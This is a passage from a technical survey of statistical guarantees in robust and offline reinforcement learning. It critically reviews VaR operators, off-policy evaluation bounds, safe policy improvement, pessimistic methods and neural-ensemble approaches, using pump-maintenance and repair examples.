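| Credible region, weighted L1 | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 454.1 ± 4.2 | −5,290 ± 1,084 | −5,408 ± 225 |
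| Soft-robust | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 460.6 ± 0.0 | −3,647 ± 95 | −6,933 ± 154 |
| Hoeffding | 51.5 ± 6.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −8,648 ± 60 | −9,127 ± 141 |

The VaR operator's clearest gains are in the population problem, where both versions of it beat every credible region. On RiverSwim, the differences between the VaR operator and the credible regions are well within the error margins. On the inventory problem, the soft-robust method scored best, though according to Lobo and colleagues it maximises the mean return and gives no probabilistic guarantee. When they lowered the confidence level to 70%, that method also beat the VaR operator on RiverSwim and the larger population problem. They suggest that optimising the mean works better when users need less robustness.

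These scores measure only the policies. The table omits the guarantee $\hat\rho$ that each method computed, so readers can't judge how tight the guarantees were. The test models also came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiment couldn't reveal a bad prior. The comparison leaves out RSVF and uses ordinary and weighted credible regions instead.

### Why dividing the failure probability still leaves slack

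The guarantee is loose because it requires the inequality to hold in every state at once, while the user wants a bound on a single return, in which errors from different states can cancel. The union bound adds little slack, even when the posteriors for different states are independent.

In the earlier example with 100 repair sites, the VaR operator uses the 0.05% quantile at each site and guarantees 63.5 successful repairs, the same as the ideal rectangular set. The policy's actual VaR is 79.2. The guarantee is lower because the framework ignores how uncertainties combine across states and actions, which Lobo and colleagues name as its main limitation. They suggest that replacing VaR with Conditional Value at Risk, the average over the worst outcomes, might account for correlations.

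A Bayesian planner can remove much of the slack in the guarantee after choosing the policy. The planner draws complete models from the posterior, computes the policy's return under each, and reports the 5% quantile. This is the policy's own VaR, the highest valid bound for it. For the repair crew, it raises the guarantee from 63.5 to 79.2. Each draw requires only one ordinary policy evaluation. The draws should be fresh, because the planner has already used the old ones to choose the policy. Lobo and colleagues compute essentially this number on their test models, but use it as a score rather than a guarantee.

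The final evaluation can't repair the choice of policy. The operator may have chosen a policy whose worst steps look better individually over one whose errors cancel, and the evaluation won't identify the rejected policy.

### Quantile Bayesian risk MDPs

*Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou) uses nearly the same operator for a different purpose. Its program keeps collecting data as it acts, and raising the quantile level shifts it from being cautious about poorly known actions to trying them.

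The paper gives a lower bound on the true return. For independent Dirichlet posteriors and a fixed deterministic policy, with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, nesting the quantile at level $1-(1-\delta)^{1/S}$ gives values below the true ones in every state. This is the Lobo result with independence replacing the union bound, so the improvement is negligible. The result doesn't apply to a hierarchical prior that links the states. The chosen policy counts as fixed here because the probability is conditional on the log.

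#### What happens in large samples

The more useful addition is a theorem about how the nested value varies across logs. It assumes that the operator follows the policy $\pi$ being evaluated and visits every state in a stable share of the $N$ recorded steps. From a given starting state, the gap between the nested value and the true value is then approximately

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt N}\sum_s x_s\,\sigma_s\,(z_\alpha+Z_s)$$

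Here $x_s$ is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and the $Z_s$ are independent standard normal errors. The factor $\sigma_s$ is larger for states that appear rarely in the log or whose next-state values vary a lot. The normal quantile $z_\alpha$ is $-1.645$ for $\alpha=0.05$.

If the planner uses $\alpha=0.05$ in every state instead of dividing it among the states for a union bound, this expansion implies that the nested value is too high only if the random part, $\sum_s x_s\sigma_sZ_s$, exceeds $1.645\sum_sx_s\sigma_s$. The standard deviation of the random part is $\sqrt{\sum_sx_s^2\sigma_s^2}$, which is never more than $\sum_sx_s\sigma_s$, so the bound on the return is too high in at most 5% of large logs. For the repair crew, with approximately Gaussian errors, leaving $\alpha$ undivided would raise the nested guarantee from 63.5 to 71.8.

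With small logs, the planner still needs to divide the allowed error probability among the sites. Suppose there are 100 independent sites, each with a 4% chance of being almost impossible to repair, and that repairs at the other sites succeed 80% of the time. The 5% quantile of the success rate is 0.8 at every site, so the bound without division is 80 expected repairs. But there is a 98% chance that at least one site is bad, which would put the true expected number below 80. A planner can't easily tell from the theorem how large a log must be before the Gaussian case applies. Evaluating the final policy on fresh posterior draws avoids that problem.

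#### The online algorithm does not report a bound

In the paper's proposed algorithm, the quantile level starts low and gradually rises as learning proceeds, fastest for the state-action pairs with the fewest visits. A guarantee would require the opposite, because the estimates for those pairs are the least certain. Once the level passes one half, the computed value tends to exceed the true value, which makes the program explore.

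The algorithm's own guarantee concerns regret, the total return lost by not following the best policy from the start. Averaged over the prior, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ interactions, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. This guarantee does not provide a lower bound on the return of the policy in use at any moment. A planner who wants such a bound would have to compute it separately, with the quantile level held low.

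## Why not test the chosen policy on held-out data instead?

The planner can choose a policy with one part of the log and estimate its return from the rest. If the planner fixes the policy before looking at the test data, a bound on its return doesn't need an ambiguity set. However, the log records what happened under the operator's policy, not the new one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) deal with this in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* by reweighting the logged episodes.

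### Reweighting the log

An episode is one complete run, such as the life of one pump. Suppose the operator's policy $\pi_b$ chose actions with known probabilities, and episode $i$ had return $R_i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its reweighted return under a new policy $\pi$ is

$$X_i=R_i\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The product is the importance weight, the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the planner doesn't need a model. The average of the $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return if the operator had some chance of taking each action that the new policy takes. Otherwise the estimate is too low on average, but a lower bound based on it is still valid.

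A concentration inequality turns the average into a bound. Hoeffding's inequality works badly here because its margin is proportional to the largest value that $X_i$ could take. Thomas and colleagues tested it on 100,000 episodes, each 20 steps long, of mountain car, a standard control problem. The reweighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but in principle one could have exceeded a billion, so Hoeffding's lower bound was about −5.8 million.

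Their solution is to cap each reweighted return at a number $c$, so that $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound for the capped returns also holds for the original ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi,P^\star)\ge\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\bar Y$ and $V$ are the mean and sample variance of the $n$ capped returns. The planner must not choose $c$ from the same episodes, so Thomas and colleagues set aside 5% of the log for that. Their 95% bound for mountain car was 0.154.

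Held-out testing gives a frequentist guarantee in the form of a numerical lower bound on the policy's return. For a policy fixed in advance, the bound exceeds the true return in at most a fraction $\delta$ of logs. Showing a small gain can still take a great deal of data. In a simulator that Thomas and colleagues built from a company's website records, the existing advertising policy earned 0.0765 clicks per episode and a new one earned 0.086. The 95% bound for the new policy was 0.077 with 2 million episodes, just enough to certify an improvement, and 0.0803 with 5 million.

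### How the weights grow with the horizon

Suppose the pump operator picks one of the three lubricants at random each week, and the planner wants to evaluate a policy that always uses A. A ten-week episode counts only if the operator picked A every week, which has probability $1/3^{10}=1/59{,}049$. That episode gets a weight of 59,049. A model-based planner can instead use every week in which the operator applied A, about a third of the log.

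More generally, if the new policy is at most $C$ times as likely as the old one to take any action, the weight can reach $C^H$ over $H$ steps. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show that the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^H$. The method works well when the new policy is close to the old one. For instance, with $C=1.05$ and 20 steps, the weight never exceeds 2.7.

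The two approaches need different things:

| | Reweighted episodes | Robust MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's action probabilities | Must be known | Not needed |
| Records | Whole, independent episodes | Single transitions |
| State | May omit relevant information | Must contain everything that affects the next transition |
| Amount of data | Can grow exponentially with the horizon | Enough for each relevant state-action pair |
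| Policies covered | One, fixed in advance | All |

Other methods avoid some of these requirements. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) replaces the weights with a confidence set for the policy's value function. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) resamples the log and fits a transition model to each sample. This can require much less data, but the confidence level is only approximate.

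### Planning on one part and certifying on the other

A held-out test only evaluates a policy, so another method has to find the policy first. Testing several policies on the same data raises the error rate, as with the separate bounds for the three lubricants. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore uses a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

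A policy picked for its high estimated return will often fail the test, so Thomas and colleagues look for one that they predict will pass. They also consider mixtures that follow the new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise, which keeps the weights small. In the pump example, a mixture with $\alpha=0.1$ has a weight of at most 6.2 over ten weeks instead of 59,049, but it also gains less from the new policy.

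Robust planning is another good way to choose the candidate. It tends to avoid actions with little data, which are also the hardest to certify. The planner can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the log into two parts before looking at the outcomes.
2. Solve a robust MDP on the first part, trying several radii or shapes if desired, and settle on one policy.
3. Compute a lower bound for that policy from the second part and report it.

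The ambiguity set in the second step doesn't need a stated coverage level, because all the confidence comes from the third step. For the third step, the planner can reweight episodes or use the held-out Bellman check from the discussion of splitting the log. The Bellman check avoids the weights but needs a Markov state. A planner reporting the higher of the robust return and the held-out bound must give each a failure probability of $\delta/2$.

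Certifying the policy on held-out data can remove much of the looseness that rectangularity causes. In the repair example, a rectangular set built from 64 past repairs at each of 100 sites guaranteed 63.5 successes. Suppose the planner holds out half of those repairs, 3,200 in all, and 80% of the held-out repairs succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees 77.8 successes at 95% confidence without a prior. The guarantee is higher because the inequality directly bounds the total, in which errors at different sites can cancel.

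This calculation relies on the repairs being separate trials. If the logged repair at each site had used one of two methods chosen at random, and the planner reweighted the whole round as one episode, the weight could reach $2^{100}$.

### Guarantees relative to an existing policy

Often the user already has a policy, called the baseline, and wants to know only whether a new one is better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximise the worst-case improvement over the baseline $\pi_b$:

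$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(\rho(\pi,P)-\rho(\pi_b,P)\big)$$

If the set contains $P^\star$, the true improvement is at least this large. The optimal value is never negative, because the planner can keep the baseline.

Their example shows how a policy certain to improve on the baseline can still have a very low robust return. In the first state, whose outcomes are known exactly, the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline. Both policies then take the same action in a second state, where the rest of the return could be anything from −10 to 10, so the new policy's robust return is −9. A planner who compares −9 with the baseline's best case of 10 rejects the new policy, although it is better by exactly 1 under every model in the set.

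So the user gets a number for the improvement but not for the return. To bound the return, the user can add the improvement to a lower bound on the baseline's return, estimated from past episodes. Suppose the average return in those episodes is high enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that the baseline earns at least 4, and the ambiguity set has 97.5% coverage. With a guaranteed improvement of 1, the new policy then earns at least 5 with 95% confidence.

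Petrik and colleagues prove that maximising the guaranteed improvement is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, because a single model has to determine the returns of both policies. As with the percentile criterion, the best policy may also have to randomise. In another of their examples, no single action guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between two of them guarantees an improvement of 0.5.

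If the planner knows exactly how the baseline's actions behave, $\rho(\pi_b,P)$ is constant and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Petrik and colleagues approximate this case by treating the estimates for the baseline's actions as exact, which gives no guarantee when those estimates are wrong. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add that if the baseline takes each action some of the time, the approximation amounts to trusting the whole estimated model.

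#### Following the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method called SPIBB. The planner sets a threshold $N_\wedge$ on the number of observations. For any state-action pair with fewer observations, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability of taking that action. In each state, it gives the remaining probability to the action that looks best in the nominal model $\bar P$.

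They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}-\big(\rho(\pi,\bar P)-\rho(\pi_b,\bar P)\big)$$

and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute return. Laroche and colleagues call the bound Bayesian, but it rests on a concentration inequality for a fixed true model, so it is a frequentist statement.

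The user can calculate $\zeta$, but it is usually too large to help. One test used a grid with 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and a threshold of 20. At 95% confidence, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 128, although no return in this problem exceeds 1. In the experiments, the method was much safer than the theorem guarantees. At this threshold, even the average over the worst 1% of runs did not fall below the baseline.

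In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduce the data the theorem requires. They replace each transition with a series of yes-or-no steps (does the process move to the first state, and if not, to the second?). Each step has only two outcomes, which removes the factor $2^S$. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$, returns of at most 1 and a permitted loss of 0.1 at 90% confidence, the original formula requires about 100 million observations per state-action pair and theirs requires about 21 million. They also derive a tighter bound, but it still requires over 10 million, which they call infeasible.

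Extra knowledge can reduce the data requirement further. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool observations from state-action pairs that share the same unknown probabilities, such as the chance of slipping on ice anywhere on a frozen lake. In their tests, pooling combined with ruling out poor actions in advance improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude. (Their formula for $N_\wedge$ has $\zeta$ where Wienhöft and colleagues have $\zeta^2$, which understates the requirement tenfold at $\zeta=0.1$.) *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) gives a bound that depends on the number of well-observed pairs instead of all pairs. Even so, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the data needed per pair for the general guarantee as substantial.

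A held-out test can also certify an improvement. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner may decline to choose an action and leave the decision to the baseline. Held-out data provide a lower bound on the improvement. In more than 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the error rate was at most 5%.

### Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed log. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the estimated value of poorly known actions, often $\kappa/\sqrt n$ for a state-action pair observed $n$ times. The planner then solves an ordinary MDP with the penalised rewards.

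A large enough penalty gives a valid lower bound. If the true distribution is within an L1 distance $\psi$ of the observed frequencies, the estimated value of the next state is too high by at most $\psi/2$ times the range of $\hat v$. A penalty of $\gamma$ times this amount satisfies the condition of the Bellman lemma, so with probability $1-\delta$ the penalised value is below the policy's true value in every state. The user can report this number, but it is never higher than the robust return for the same L1 set, because the penalty assumes the largest possible loss while the robust planner subtracts only the loss in the actual worst case.

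Theorems about pessimism often concern how good the policy is. Let $b(s,a)$ be the penalty, and suppose it covers errors in both directions. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\rho(\pi,P^\star)-\rho(\hat\pi,P^\star)\le2\,\mathbb E_{\pi,P^\star}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t b(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is therefore nearly as good as any policy $\pi$ that mostly visits states and takes actions that are common in the log. This is a good reason to be pessimistic, but the user can't calculate the right-hand side because it depends on which states $\pi$ would visit under the unknown true model.

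People often tune the penalty for performance, and the penalised value is then no longer a bound. Laroche and colleagues tested a penalty method on their grid, and it worked best with $\kappa=0.003$. A penalty based on the L1 radius at 90% confidence would need $\kappa$ of about 3.3, roughly a thousand times as large. At 0.003 the average return was very good, but some runs on small logs were catastrophic. At 0.004 and above, the policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. The robust MDP planner in the same test did this too, so an overly large ambiguity set can lead to a bad policy as well as a loose bound.

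### Interval MDPs and verification

Formal verification, which proves that systems meet precise specifications, usually uses interval MDPs as its robust model. An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst case for a state-action pair, the planner gives each next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the least valuable states first, up to their upper limits.

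Specifications often concern the probability of reaching or avoiding certain states. If lubricant A keeps the pump running each week with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the pump runs for all four weeks with probability at least $0.7^4\approx0.24$. If the intervals contain the true model with 95% confidence, the user can report 0.24 as a lower bound with the same confidence.

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Suilen, Simão and colleagues alternate between collecting data and computing a robust policy and its worst-case value. They assume that the planner knows which transitions are possible. They state that intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality contain the whole model with the chosen probability.

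The paper's printed formula mistakenly divides each interval's margin by the number of transitions, when the union bound requires dividing the permitted error rate. With 100 uncertain transitions, 1,000 observations of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, the correct margin is 0.064, but the printed formula gives 0.0004. An interval that narrow would miss a true probability of 0.5 in well over 90% of logs.

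A user who stops collecting data once the worst-case value looks good enough also needs the wider intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. Suilen and colleagues also propose Bayesian intervals, which can widen again when new data conflict with old. This helps if the environment changes, but they prove only that the intervals converge in a fixed environment, so the worst-case value has no stated confidence level.

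The planner can avoid intervals altogether by evaluating the final policy on fresh posterior draws, as suggested for the VaR operator. With only a few draws, it can report the policy's lowest return across them instead of the 5% quantile. With 90 draws, the chance that all of them miss the worst 5% of the posterior is $0.95^{90}$, or about 1%, so the lowest return is a valid 95% Bayesian lower bound with probability at least about 99%.

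## When does a stated guarantee fail in use?

A planner can do every calculation correctly and still report a bound that is too high, because the 1−δ claim depends on assumptions that often can't be tested with the logged data. If the estimate converges to the wrong number, more data only narrows the margin around that number.

### Causes missing from the log

Suppose the pump has a light or a heavy load each week, with equal probability, and nobody records which. With lubricant A, it keeps running with probability 0.95 in a light week and 0.65 in a heavy one. If a policy always uses A, the pump keeps running each week with probability 0.8, and the return is 3.57. The operator can see the load and uses A in 80% of light weeks and 20% of heavy ones. As a result, four fifths of the logged weeks with A are light, and the observed frequency with which the pump keeps running under A approaches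 0.89 instead of 0.8.

The table shows the results of applying the 95% Hoeffding set for three lubricants to such logs. The typical guarantee is the one for an observed frequency of 0.89.

| Weeks of data on A | Typical guarantee | Logs in which the guarantee is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 0% |
| 100 | 2.96 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.11 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.70 | over 99.9% |

With 100 weeks the bound is usually correct, but only because the margin is wide enough to absorb the bias.

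Statisticians call the load an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the action and the outcome. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, derives the size of the bias for a hidden cause $u$ that takes a fresh, independent value at every step. The true transition probability is a reweighted average over the log:

$$P^\star(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb E_{\text{log}}\Big[\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)}\,\mathbf 1(s')\;\Big|\;s,a\Big]$$

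Here $\pi_b$ is the operator's policy, and $\mathbf 1(s')$ is 1 if the next state is $s'$ and 0 otherwise. The planner can't compute the weights without seeing $u$, but can bound them by assuming that $u$ changes the operator's odds of taking an action by at most a factor $\Gamma$. In the pump example the true $\Gamma$ is 4. Each logged failure then counts for at most 2.5 failures, so the survival probability is at least 0.725 and the return at least 2.88, before any allowance for sampling error. A planner who assumed $\Gamma=2$ would get a lower bound of 4.02 on the return, which is still too high.

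This range of possible probabilities is an ambiguity set, and Bruns-Smith gets sharper bounds from a robust MDP that also uses expert limits on how much the hidden cause can affect outcomes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting data on the hidden cause when it is wide. A narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed limit is large enough, and the true $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the log.

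The bias also affects actions with plenty of data, so pessimism about rarely tried actions doesn't fix it. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes this point about conservative Q-learning, a popular method that lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

A persistent hidden cause is harder to deal with, even if the operator ignores it. Suppose half of all pumps have a permanent flaw, and flawed pumps survive each week with probability 0.65 and sound ones with probability 0.95. The average return is 4.65. Sound pumps last seven times as long, so they account for most of the log, and the pooled weekly survival frequency approaches 0.91. Treating this as the survival probability of a single Markov state gives a return of 5.59, but the recorded state isn't Markov, because a pump that has run for a year is probably sound. Reweighting whole episodes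 still works if the operator's choices don't depend on the flaw. If they do, Bruns-Smith finds the existing bounds too conservative for practical use, and notes that persistent hidden causes are typical in medicine.

Errors in the recorded actions can also bias the estimates. If a clerk records lubricant A for some weeks when the crew used a better one, A looks better than it is. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Unseen*, use the next state as evidence about the true action. Their method gives large-sample confidence intervals for a policy's return, under assumptions that let the data identify that return.

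### Changes after the log ends

A larger log shrinks the ambiguity set but doesn't limit how much conditions can change between logging and deployment. Suppose the log has 10,000 weeks of each lubricant, and the pump kept running in 80% of the weeks with lubricant A. The margin on the survival probability is about 0.015, and the guaranteed return is 3.40. If the water then becomes slightly more corrosive and the survival probability falls to 0.75, the true return is 3.08.

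The planner can allow for this by increasing the radius by the largest plausible change in the transition probabilities. If the new probabilities are within an L1 distance $\kappa$ of the old ones, the triangle inequality implies that a radius of $\psi+\kappa$ keeps the original coverage. With $\kappa=0.1$, the pump's guarantee is 2.95, which is correct after the change. The value of $\kappa$ has to come from knowledge of the site. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) studies one-step decisions in which the deployment setting differs from the logged one and a cause is missing from the log.

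### Estimated rewards

The guarantee also assumes known rewards. If the planner has only estimates, each off by at most $\varepsilon$, the return changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so the planner can subtract this amount from the bound. In the pump example, if the company is only 95% confident that a running week is worth at least 0.9, rather than certain that it is worth exactly 1, the bound falls from 2.34 to 2.11. Its confidence falls to 90%, because either the reward interval or the transition bound can fail.

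### A wrong prior

A Bayesian bound can fail when its prior is too confident. Suppose the supplier's tests on other pumps suggest a Beta(90, 10) prior for lubricant A, and the company's own log has 8 good weeks out of 10. The 95% lower bound on the return is then about 4.1, compared with 1.91 under a uniform prior. If the true survival probability is 0.8, the supplier's prior has made the bound higher than the true return.

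More data helps in this example. With 800 good weeks out of 1,000, the bound under the same prior is about 3.5, just below the true return. But more data corrects the bound slowly for rare events, such as the rare successes in the earlier counterexample, and for state-action pairs that seldom appear in the log. A planner who doubts the prior can compute the bound under several reasonable priors and report the lowest result.

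### Choices made after seeing the bounds

A stated guarantee can fail when the user chooses the confidence level after seeing the bounds. Suppose a new policy's true return is just below the known return of the current policy. A manager who wants to switch lowers the confidence level, to 80% if necessary, until the bound exceeds the known return. Even if each bound has exactly its stated error rate, the manager will wrongly announce an improvement for about 20% of logged datasets, and some of those announcements will quote a confidence level of 95% or more. The overall error rate depends on the lowest level the manager would have accepted.

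A Bayesian can look at bounds for every $\delta$, because this doesn't change the posterior. Choosing the prior or the model by its bound is different, because each posterior is correct only if its own assumptions are correct. A company that tried both priors above and reported the higher bound would report 4.1.

The same problem arises when an analyst tries several definitions of the state and keeps the one with the highest guarantee. The analyst can divide $\delta$ among the definitions, as with the ten weighted sets, or test the final policy on separate data. Neither correction helps if the chosen definition isn't Markov.

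### Valid bounds that don't help

A bound that holds with the stated confidence can still be useless, like the lower bound of −5.8 million in the mountain car test, or the pump's 2.34 when the current routine is known to return 3.0. Users can detect this by comparing the bound with the worst possible return and the current policy's known return, and more data or a better-shaped uncertainty set may improve it. An invalid bound is harder to notice because it often looks attractive, and correcting it can produce a useless one. In the example with the unrecorded load, dropping every limit on $\Gamma$ lowers the guarantee to 1.67, not far above the 1 that a running pump earns in its first week.

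### Aggregated states and approximate values

A problem with millions of states has too little data for each one, so planners often merge similar states into groups. This creates a hidden cause, because the merged record no longer shows which original state the process was in. Suppose new pumps survive each week with probability 0.9 and worn ones with probability 0.5, and 90% of the logged weeks came from new pumps. Pumps in the merged state appear to survive each week with probability 0.86, which is far too high for a policy that keeps pumps until they are worn.

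If the rewards within each group are equal and the members' next-group distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$, adding $\varepsilon$ to the radius restores coverage. But records of groups alone are not enough to determine $\varepsilon$, and in this example it is 0.8, which makes the set very large.

Planners may instead keep the detailed states and approximate the value function, usually with a neural network. The Bellman lemma requires its inequality to hold in every state that the policy can reach, but training usually makes only the average squared error small. If the inequality fails by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee must be corrected by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The largest failure is hard to find over a continuous range of states, and checking a sample of states may miss it.

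### Why a neural ensemble has no known coverage

Many offline methods train several neural networks to predict the next state, each from different random initial weights, and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The ensemble resembles an ambiguity set, but its construction doesn't establish a coverage probability, meaning a known probability of containing the true model. An ensemble of ten networks almost certainly doesn't contain the exact true model. The networks also share an architecture and much or all of their training data, so they can make the same wrong prediction, especially far from the data.

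Even ten exact draws from a correct posterior would be too few, because there is a 60% chance that all ten would miss the worst 5% of returns. A larger ensemble doesn't solve the problem, because its draws would still be approximate.

### What recent offline methods prove

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to giving users a number they can act on before deployment. Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble, simulates the policy in its models, and reports the median return together with the spread. They also bound the policy's regret, the amount by which its return falls short of the best policy's:

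$$\text{regret}\le2R_{\max}\sup_\pi\sqrt{1-\exp\Big(-\frac{I^\pi}{1-\gamma}\Big)}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret. $I^\pi$ is the average relative entropy between the true dynamics and the posterior's models over the states that policy $\pi$ visits. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is uninformative unless $I^\pi$ is below about 0.003 for every policy. The bound also depends on the unknown true dynamics, so Fellows and colleagues estimate it from the models' prediction errors on the logged data and their disagreement with one another. This estimate can miss errors in states that the new policy visits but the logged data doesn't cover.

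A second theorem shows that, under regularity conditions, average regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ once the logs are large enough, but the constant is unknown. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that such results have little practical use for judging a particular dataset.

The reported median is not a 95% lower bound. A lower quantile, which the paper mentions as an option, would be closer to one, but its confidence level would depend on how well the ensemble approximates the posterior. The planner's settings are also chosen by the highest predicted value, which favours settings whose predictions are too high.

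In simulation, the average prediction error was 120 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, compared with 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way of estimating a policy's return. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the errors were 70 and 550. The true return stayed within the predicted range whenever the method's own diagnostic indicated that the models were well calibrated. These tests used five environments and three random seeds, and even 15 independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

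Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) claim a lower bound in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. Their method, PhyB, draws ten models from a larger pool, keeps the five with the lowest predicted values for the current state and action, and averages them with more weight on the lower values. The theorem again relies on a coverage assumption, that the ensemble contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$. Training the networks doesn't establish this.

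Even if the ensemble always contains the true model, the theorem allows the computed value to exceed the true return by up to

$$\frac{\lambda\gamma\log k}{1-\gamma}$$

on average over ensembles, where $k$ is the number of models kept and $\lambda$ controls how evenly the method weights them. The excess arises because the true model may be the worst of the five, and averaging it with better ones raises the value. With the paper's settings of $k=5$ and $\lambda=0.33$, and with $\gamma=0.99$, the allowance is about 53 units of reward. The claim of a strict lower bound therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. In the learning curve that Lin, Wang and Zheng show for HalfCheetah, the predicted return did stay below the true one, but this is evidence about one simulated task.

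*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSPO, a method that drops pessimism. PSPO gives more weight to models that agree with the current value estimates, rather than to models that better explain the logged transitions. On three HalfCheetah datasets, the weights became so uneven that the effective number of models was only 1.3 to 2.0 out of ten. The theorems show that the procedure converges under certain conditions and that a small policy update improves the return under fixed model weights, but they don't bound the return in the real environment. The predicted returns consistently exceeded the actual ones, so they would have failed as guarantees, although the paper presents the gap as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism.

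PhyB and PSPO do produce good policies. On 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, their average scores were 91.0 and 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method in the comparison. (A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one.)

### The case against conservatism

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that pessimism can prevent a planner from overcoming the limitations of a poor log. Their example is a choice between two arms, repeated 100 times. The log shows that arm 0 gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls and contains no data on arm 1. A sufficiently pessimistic planner always chooses arm 0. A Bayesian planner that maximises the average return over its posterior tries arm 1 and keeps using it if it gives higher rewards.

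Suppose a policy tries arm 1 ten times and keeps it only if more than five of the trials give a reward. If arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, this policy earns about 90 on average, while always choosing arm 0 earns 50. If arm 1 never gives a reward, the policy earns 45. Someone who wants a good average would probably accept this risk, but someone who needs the highest guaranteed return would choose arm 0, because its worst case is 50 rather than 45.

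Scaling this idea to larger problems requires long simulations. Without a penalty, the value function tends to overestimate unfamiliar actions. If the planner simulates $H$ steps before relying on the value function, the error in that final value is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.95 for 5 steps and 0.08 for 256. NEUBAY, the method of Ni and colleagues, therefore simulates until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the log, which often takes several hundred steps. A stricter cutoff shortened the simulations and reduced the average score on 12 D4RL robot datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

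The benchmark results don't show a general advantage over conservative methods:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best competing average |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robot movement | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robot movement | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, maze navigation | 28.8 | 64.9 |

In the last two rows, the comparison covers only methods that learn a transition model. NEUBAY had the highest mean on 7 of 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality ones with narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties lowered the average across the D4RL robot datasets. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset using returns from the true environment, as is common for these benchmarks, so the scores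 don't show what a planner with only logged data would achieve.

These results are a good reason not to assume that the most pessimistic policy performs best. A user may still need a lower bound, because a policy with a high average return can do badly in the worst 5% of plausible models. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety matters, although a penalty alone doesn't provide a confidence level. A planner can also choose a policy for its average return and then certify it separately, with held-out data or fresh draws from a posterior that the user trusts.

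### Checks on real data

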